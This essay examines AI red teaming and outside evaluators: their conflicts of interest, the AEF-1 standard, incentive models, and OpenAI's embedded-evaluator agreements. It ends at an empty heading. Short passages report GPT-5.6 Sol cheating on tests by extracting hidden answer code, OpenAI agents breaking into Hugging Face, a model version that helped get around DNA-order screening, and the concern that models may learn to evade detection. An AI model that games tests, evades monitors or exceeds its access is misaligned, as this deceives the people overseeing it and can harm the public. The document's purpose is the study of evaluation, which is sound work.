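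In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced the approach used in older safety-critical fields with vaguer tests of their own, justifying the change with talk of an arms race and of speculative threats to humanity's existence. In those older fields, such as nuclear power, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West call the change "safety revisionism" and argue that it speeds up the military's adoption of models that couldn't meet the older standards.

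To establish with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 3 million representative trials without a failure. A red team, which may spend three weeks on deliberately unrepresentative trials, can prove that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe enough to help decide whom to kill.

Defenders of military AI could answer that armed forces have their own rules for testing weapons, and that much of what they do with language models is paperwork. OMB's memo on ideological bias exempts national security systems on similar grounds, because other policies govern them. This answers Khlaaf only if commanders apply the weapons-testing rules to a commercial model before they use it in targeting, which outsiders can seldom check. Her claim about motives is also harder to prove than her claim about methods, because a company can sincerely believe in its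 tests for biological weapons and still have no adequate test for a targeting system.

### Whether less testing would mean more freedom

Defenders of red teaming can answer these charges without defending every refusal. Some refusals protect people outside the conversation, such as those a virus would infect or a classmate shown in a fake nude picture. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, who want companies to protect speech better, call safeguards "natural and necessary" but object to rules that are vague or out of proportion to the danger.

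Red teams can also look for the harms that the critics care about. One tester could work as persistently to make a model refuse a nurse's question as another does to extract a recipe for poison, and the company could treat either result as a failure. Developers already run paired tests for political bias. Anthropic published one in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of prompts, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models to grade the answers, but it released the method so that others could check it.

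Stopping the tests wouldn't end companies' control, because they would still choose the training data and write the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. No red team had asked for the change. A red team that tested each new set of instructions might have caught it before the public did.

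This reply is strongest when the public can see the results. If a confidential exercise leads to a new filter, users learn no more about the company's decisions than if an engineer had chosen the filter privately. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a refusal results from a law, a company policy or a government request, and to publish how they respond to government requests for changes. With this information, the festival medic would still get a refusal, but she would know which rule to challenge and who had made it.

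## Whether evaluators can be independent of AI money

Arguments over whether red teaming reduces harm, helps sales or controls users would be easier to settle if everyone trusted the same outside evaluators. Those evaluators need salaries, access to unreleased models and enough experience to understand them, and much of this comes from AI companies or from people who got rich from them. A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal tie that could bias an evaluator, or that an outsider could reasonably expect to bias one. So far, critics have mostly pointed to such ties rather than to cases where one changed a published finding.

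### How a tie can bias an honest evaluator

Most evaluations end in a judgment. Suppose an AI agent ignores a restriction in 3 of 200 runs, and in two of those runs the instructions were unclear. The tester could accurately write either that violations were rare and mostly had an innocent explanation, or that the agent sometimes ignored its instructions. A financial tie to an AI company can bias the evaluation just by influencing which description she chooses, or whether she spends another week investigating.

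Fees are the most obvious tie. A consulting firm that hopes to keep a client may soften its report without being told to. It may double-check the harshest paragraph of a draft but not the mildest, and over several drafts the report will become less critical without anyone adding a false statement. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives systematically push findings towards what managers want.

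A donor who owns AI shares may influence a nonprofit's work without ever reading its reports. The staff know which projects attracted money last year and will probably propose more like them. If the donor's wealth is in AI shares, the money for the next grant also depends on the value of those shares.

METR has disclosed that its free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reports. METR marks every evaluation of an American company's model on its list as a partnership. The only evaluations it marks as having no company involvement are of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. METR can therefore annoy DeepSeek without losing anything, but if it fell out with OpenAI, it might have to wait for each new model's public release.

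An evaluator who used to work at an AI company may still have friends there, or shares that she can't yet sell. If she left angry, she could be too harsh. A job that an evaluator hopes to get can matter as much as one he used to have. That hope can influence him even without an offer if everyone in the field knows that the big developers pay well and hire people whose work they admire.

Personal relationships are the hardest tie to measure. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. People tend to assume that a friend's team has done its job properly, and so check it less. Evaluators embedded in a developer, as six METR researchers now are at Anthropic, will form more of these friendships.

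### Effective altruism and suspicion in Washington

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its donors have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the best uses of both, so they fund much of the research on such risks. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to the movement and to the companies they would police. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the leading developers. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

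A lead outside investigator of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR began as a team at the research centre Christiano used to run, and became independent in 2023. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This is a good answer if discussions about the appointment also began after it ended.

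Evaluators who are too close to AI companies might go easy on them, while those whose donors fear a catastrophe might exaggerate the danger. The Substack writer Kevin Bass combines these two suspicions in one theory. He claims that frightening stories about AI raise Anthropic's value, which enriches the charities of Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic shareholder, and that these charities support METR, which then reviews Anthropic favorably. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the theory without checking it.

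Forbes reported that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that is at most about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz says the foundation holds all the shares and he gets no personal benefit from them. That would remove the motive of private profit, but a foundation with a stake of that size would still have $770 million less to give away if the shares fell by 10%.

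The theory's claim that reviews will be kind is weaker. METR, for example, found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome the faster improvement and regulators might find it alarming, so it is hard to say whether a biased evaluator would have raised or lowered the figure.

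### Bak-Coleman's map of the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations that aims to make independent evaluation more rigorous. Transluce's *Governance* says that Transluce founded and chairs the network. On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter's first condition is that evaluators should be "meaningfully independent".

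Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a blog post of 28 November, doubts that the Forum's members meet this condition. He mapped the links between AI companies, charities and evaluators and found that the same names recurred. One METR board member had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, had been an adviser at OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy, which is part of the effective altruism movement. With a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bak-Coleman sees the members as part of one system in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three.

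Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell as the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would accept that evaluator's word about an oil spill. He expects critics to reply that particular people have sold their shares or changed their minds, but he says his complaint is about the structure and whether the public can trust it. His test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

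The oil comparison is persuasive about appearances, but the map treats very different ties alike. A past job at a company doesn't reveal what someone now thinks of it. Hedley, for example, helped organise an open letter in 2025 that asked two state attorneys general to stop OpenAI from taking control away from its nonprofit parent. Bak-Coleman also gives no example of an evaluator who changed a finding to please a donor. He can still argue that the public may reasonably distrust the system, but he would need such an example to show that it has produced false reports.

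### The gaps in AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1, its voluntary standard from December 2025, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. He replied on 3 December 2026 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). He complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine, where a widely used policy for journal authors takes up about one page.

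His best example is a question in the AEF-1 checklist about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* avoids this problem by asking authors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found three cases that the question missed. One member of METR's team for the November report on Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI, which lists him as a contributor in its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated GPT-4o and other models.

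The first case is less damning for METR than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to METR's own report, which discloses them. METR apparently volunteered a fact that wasn't on the checklist. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, which is broad enough to cover all three cases. But this lets each evaluator decide what is relevant, a problem that a specific question for every evaluator would avoid. Readers may also wonder whether disclosure was enough, or whether METR should have taken the job-seeker off the project.

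AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, which could fill the gaps. Transluce requires staff to report potential conflicts, and may then remove them from the evaluation or have others scrutinise their work. Removal is automatic only for people who currently work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. Transluce would have to decide whether to remove a former consultant, a job applicant or the sister of a shareholder. METR's policy, as NPR describes it, balances "required skills and potential bias", which also leaves room for judgment.

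Another gap in AEF-1 is that it forbids the company under evaluation to control the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to do so. Anthropic invested in the evaluator Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. By comparison, American cardiologists who write treatment guidelines may discuss a drug if they have ties to a competing drug's maker, but they can't vote on the related recommendations.

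The Forum's newer letter is stricter. It says no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, though it is unclear whether a minority stake counts as owning. Transluce's policy deals with part of the problem. Transluce holds no shares in developers and promises to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy has the same gap, because it covers donations from developers and their current employees but not from donors whose only tie to a developer is a large block of its shares. Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that developers can use future access to influence a current evaluation. Disclosure could not fix this, because the developer decides whom to invite back.

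### Accenture's two jobs at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture's staff would evaluate it from inside. Another part of Accenture was already helping to sell Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR asked both companies about this. Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture referred NPR to press releases that didn't mention the potential conflict.

If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe for offices, their colleagues would have a harder time selling it to offices. Even if the evaluators work in a separate unit and never speak to the sales staff, they share an employer whose executives will see both sets of accounts. The arrangement conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum letter, published days later, which says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers.

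The best-known precedent is Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The case shows how consulting work for a client can become more valuable to an auditor than an honest audit. It doesn't show that Accenture has behaved like Andersen, and Accenture has far more clients to rely on than a small evaluator does.

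The case also complicates the search for evaluators without ties to effective altruism. Large consulting and defence firms are obvious candidates, and Curi mentions that the contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Such firms have few links to the movement's donors but are more likely to have something to sell to AI companies or their customers. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, but this would replace friendly evaluators with rivals, who have their own reasons to find fault.

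### What the evaluators say in reply

Evaluators and companies answer that hardly anyone has the necessary skills without also having ties to the industry. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluation, said that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Someone who has never worked with large language models might not notice that a developer's report omits an important test.

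This is a good reason to let people with ties take part, but a weaker reason to let them write the conclusions. If an evaluator adopted the cardiologists' rule, a former OpenAI employee could explain how OpenAI's monitoring works, and someone else would decide whether it is good enough. The shortage is also less severe for some subjects. A doctor, for instance, can check a chatbot's medical advice without having worked for the company that made it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate AI too.

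METR also refuses developers' money, which removes the most direct financial tie but means giving up fees that could be large. It still depends on free access to models and on donors whose wealth may grow with AI.

The last reply is that disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. Transluce, for example, published the share of its revenue that came from OpenAI and Anthropic employees, so critics can now argue about a number instead of a rumour. But readers may not know how much a disclosure should lower their trust, such as whether to trust a report 5% less or 50% less because one of its nine contributors was discussing a job with the developer.

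Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make its effects worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than volunteers who weren't told of the conflict. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect and colleagues who check their work, so the effect may be smaller for them. Still, the experiment is a reason to remove conflicts where possible rather than just disclose them.

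### When a soft report pays

A simple example with invented figures shows how an evaluator can have a financial incentive to write a soft report, even when nobody intends it. Suppose the evaluator has an ambiguous result. If it writes a harsh report, there is a 30% chance that the developer will take $2 million of future work elsewhere, an expected cost of $600,000. If it writes a soft report, there is a 10% chance that an accident or a rival's test will expose the problem and cost the evaluator $5 million in lost reputation, an expected cost of $500,000, which is $100,000 less than for the harsh report.

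In general, an evaluator gains financially from a soft report when *pL* is greater than *qR*, where *p* is the chance that a harsh report loses the evaluator work, *L* is the value of that work, *q* is the chance that somebody exposes a soft report and *R* is the damage to the evaluator's reputation. In this example the two amounts are close, so an honest report becomes the better financial choice if *p* falls below 0.25, *L* falls below about $1.67 million, *q* rises above 0.12 or *R* rises above $6 million.

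A contract that the developer can't cancel for two years might cut *p* to 0.1 and the expected cost of harshness to $0.2 million. The AI Evaluator Forum letter similarly calls for funding that evaluators can count on even if their conclusions are unflattering. Having many clients reduces *L*, because the evaluator has less to lose from any one of them. Having a second team repeat a sample of the tests could raise *q* from 0.1 to 0.3 and the expected cost of softness to $1.5 million. Disclosing the conflict makes a difference in the model only if it makes readers more suspicious and so more likely to catch a soft report.

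An evaluator that takes no fees faces a similar calculation, but it risks losing access rather than contracts. Donations can also change the result. If an alarming report had a 20% chance of attracting $4 million in new donations, the expected gain from harshness would be $0.8 million, more than its expected cost of $0.6 million. The evaluator would then have a reason to exaggerate, so replacing fees with donations can reverse a bias without removing it.

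Developers who can choose their evaluators can also get lenient reports from evaluators who ignore incentives. Suppose five evaluators would each honestly pass a doubtful model with probability 0.2, independently of one another. A developer that tries all five and publishes the best report has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance of getting a pass. In practice evaluators' opinions overlap, which lowers the figure, but over the years a lenient evaluator will still tend to get more work than a strict one. Requiring developers to publish every evaluation they commission, or to let someone else pick the evaluator, would prevent this.

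### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to submit yearly reports from private auditors they chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 of these plants.

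About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so plants could no longer reward friendly auditors or drop strict ones. Other technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, which is called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The remaining plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured pollution independently in both groups.

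Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful about the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

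The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations. The experiment linked better auditing to less harm, which no study has yet done for red teaming.

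Some of this carries over to AI. Developers choose their evaluators, as the Gujarat plants chose their auditors, and a consulting firm that wants its contract renewed has an incentive similar to the auditors'. The result about auditors who worked in both groups suggests that the same evaluators might do better work under other rules, even if defenders of the present system are right about their integrity.

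AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in Gujarat in important ways. A technician can measure the dust in a chimney again and get a comparable number, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk that an AI agent will deceive its owner. Back-checking would work well for jailbreaks, since a second team can see whether an attack still succeeds, but badly for an overall judgment about whether a model is safe. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant, whereas an American developer that dislikes its evaluator can usually do without one. Inventing readings to keep a client is also much cruder than anything critics have accused AI evaluators of. The experiment itself changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would have been enough without back-checks.

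### Drug trials and their sponsors

Medicine provides evidence of subtler bias. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), which combined studies comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device trials with other trials. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 other trials reported that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would.

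The sponsored studies didn't look worse by the usual measures of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. If anything, they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may lie in choices that those measures don't cover. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or leave a disappointing result unpublished. Sponsored papers also drew conclusions that agreed with their own results less often than other papers did.

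An AI developer can similarly pick the benchmark, limit the tester's time, or ask about biological weapons when the model's real weakness is its advice to teenagers. A careful evaluator can do excellent work on the question it receives and still leave the public with too favourable an impression of the model. The Cochrane review is therefore a better guide than the Gujarat experiment to what might go wrong when evaluators are competent and honest.

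But the review compares existing trials, and companies may sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work, so some of the difference may not come from bias. The review also concerns manufacturers that pay for the research and often run it. This describes developers' own red teams and paid contractors reasonably well, but not METR, which takes no fees. Nobody has collected enough AI evaluations to calculate a similar ratio. A first attempt could compare how evaluators with different funding sources judged the same model.

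### Other ways to pay

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model. Proposals for such a model differ mainly in who picks the evaluator.

A pooled levy like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would stop developers from choosing their assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies do. In the incentive model, the fund would cut *p* sharply, because an angry developer couldn't hire a different assessor. But if payment were voluntary, a large developer could threaten to leave the fund.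 With four equal contributors, one departure would cut the evaluators' combined budget by a quarter. A legal duty to pay would solve this, although Curi found a general consensus that Washington is unlikely to act soon.

Random assignment goes further, because even the fund's managers couldn't favour a lenient evaluator. It requires several qualified candidates for each job, and a field with a few dozen organisations may have only three or four that can test for a particular danger. Choosing randomly among three would still help, because none could count on getting the same developer next year by judging it leniently this year. However, each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

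Public funding would end evaluators' reliance on developers' money. UK AISI shows that a government institute can hire capable testers and find serious flaws. But governments have their own interests, such as promoting national AI companies or pleasing voters who think models are too "woke", and a minister can cut an evaluator's budget as easily as a client can. White House suspicion of evaluators suggests that a change of government could also change which experts count as independent.

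Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, are a model that industry created for itself. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers. Insurance gave members a reason to want strict inspections, because each would share the cost of a neighbour's explosion. AI companies have no such arrangement. Koivula and Tlaie propose adding liability laws so that developers would have large losses to insure against, but they acknowledge that insurers would struggle to price risks that could affect the whole world at once.

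An inspection body's incentives can come to resemble those of the auditors in Gujarat even if it keeps its name and technical skill. TÜV's successors, for example, became large businesses that compete for clients. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of one successor, TÜV Süd, certified that a mining company's dam near Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed about 270 people.

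| Remedy | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | Developers, in proportion to spending | If payment is voluntary, a large company can threaten to leave |
| Random assignment | A draw among qualified evaluators | Ideally a central pool | Few evaluators are qualified for each subject |
| Public funding | A government body | Taxpayers | Political pressure, and favour for national companies |
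| Inspection association | The association, at least at first | Its members | The industry runs it, and inspectors may end up competing for clients |

A compulsory levy could pay evaluators chosen by lot, and a government institute could repeat a sample of their tests. This combination would come close to the system that worked in Gujarat. It would do little about evaluators' friendships with people at AI companies or their hopes of a job there, so they would still need rules on who may work on what. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. One example would be a fund that pays generously for tests of harmless things.

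## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators who take no money from a developer still have to ask it for access to unreleased models, enough time to test them, and often permission to publish. NPR calls this "a lopsided power dynamic". Evaluators may also hold back criticism for fear of losing future access, the danger Bak-Coleman raised.

### How long evaluators get

The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reportedly agreed to give SecureBio five business days but gave it four. AEF-1 reportedly says that evaluators often need 20. The lost day matters less than the original agreement, which allowed only a quarter of that time.

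Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw on each day of testing. Its chance of finding the flaw is 34% in four days and 88% in 20 days. If it needs the first two days to get its software running, those chances fall to 19% and 85%, so practical delays reduce the chance of finding the flaw most when tests are short.

SecureBio had more time to test a later model, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. One of its tests asks an AI agent to get around the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas previous models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that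 refused every request.

Versions with all their safeguards on had refused every request from the start, so ordinary customers might never have encountered the flaw. But a jailbreak could get past the filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users. SecureBio got a second round of testing, so it could check the fix itself.

Developers have practical reasons to keep tests short. A model often changes until shortly before its release, so evaluators who start a month early may test a version that no customer will use. Each week that testing delays a release also gives rivals time to catch up. Developers could address both problems by giving evaluators early versions to practise on and the final version to check.

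Investigations of past incidents can be as rushed as pre-release testing, even though they have no release date to meet. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but were at first given only two. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers wrote in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". OpenAI's agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and files, which three people working eight hours a day would need about 49 days to read at one minute each.

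### What evaluators can see

An evaluator with the least access sends prompts to a model over the internet, much as a paying customer does. SecureBio also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what a model would do if someone defeated those protections. It tells readers which versions it received, and says so if it thinks its access was insufficient. It lists these practices as ways of meeting the AEF-1 standard, which binds evaluators and so can't require developers to give them more access.

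In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that shows the limits of testing from outside. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without safeguards, along with the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about the company's practices. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

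The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it got 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of rival models.

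METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But it warned that if later models appeared to behave much better, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". This is the main scientific argument for embedding evaluators in a company, where they can look at training records and at how a model behaved outside tests.

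### Permission to publish

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol began with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on information it hadn't made public. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

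METR could still publish anything that relied only on public information, and it thinks companies can reasonably check a report for trade secrets. Developers would probably show evaluators less if evaluators could publish all of it. The objection is to who decides what counts as a secret. A communications department's job is to protect the company's reputation, so its role in approving a report is harder to defend than the lawyers' role.

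Giving developers the right to block reports can mislead the public even if they rarely use it. Suppose that 20 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and developers block 10 of those reports and no others. The public sees 90 reports, of which 10, or 11%, describe a serious problem, when the true share is 20%. If evaluators may at least announce that a developer blocked a report, readers will know that ten are missing and can guess that those reports described serious problems.

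The same reasoning applies to redactions, the passages that a developer removes. SecureBio's rules let developers mark confidential business information but not hide a poor result. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether the gap affects its conclusions. METR and Redwood had weaker terms for their summer pilot at OpenAI. They gave the company a 61-page report but published only a summary, and CNA reports that they couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

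SecureBio's own rules don't help readers if Anthropic refuses it permission to publish its embedded work there.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give evaluators access to more than a finished model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator gets only what OpenAI thinks is required for the subject it studies.

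| Evaluator | Subject | Access includes | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training data, records of flagged behaviour, some staff | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, records of what it did, monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
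| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has four months to examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims support one another. A clean record of internal use, for instance, would be much less reassuring if nobody could detect the reasoning.

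OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was off for a week in June. Apollo could look for evidence in the program's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If Apollo found no evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report the engineer's remark.

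This rule prevents half-remembered remarks from being published as findings. It also lets the company decide which of its employees' statements count, even though employees are most useful to investigators when they say things the company wouldn't.

Apollo's terms on redaction are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It will also list the questions that it couldn't assess, which matters because Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

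METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it examines. It had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour that included internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover. Transluce has six weeks for its assessment. It and OpenAI also plan a further assessment, of about eight weeks in early 2027, of how test results inform decisions to release a model.

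The blogger thezvi is glad that the agreements exist but notes that none of them requires a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calling for such checks and for independent assessments of serious incidents. The signatories also wanted companies to use several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has hired four evaluators, but their subjects overlap so little that they will rarely have a chance to disagree.

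### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply to critics

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asks readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

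Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes work laptops and internal tools, which is closer to what Altman promised. But Anthropic also decides which evaluators get these terms, and it gave SecureBio more limited ones.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what evaluators learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. She is right by the standards of 2025, when outside testers mostly examined finished or nearly finished products.

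CNA reports that the companies also worry evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. But ordinary employees can also leave for a rival, and companies manage that risk with contracts and security measures rather than by denying staff access to Slack. During the summer pilot, the outside researchers used devices that never left OpenAI's premises. Precautions like this address the risk of leaks without limiting what evaluators may ask.

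The dispute matters more because OpenAI promised more than a pilot. Altman made the promise while the company was under pressure over the Hugging Face attack, and he immediately got credit for it. Two months later, OpenAI presented the narrower agreements as support for a different commitment it had made at the White House.

### The employees who talked to METR

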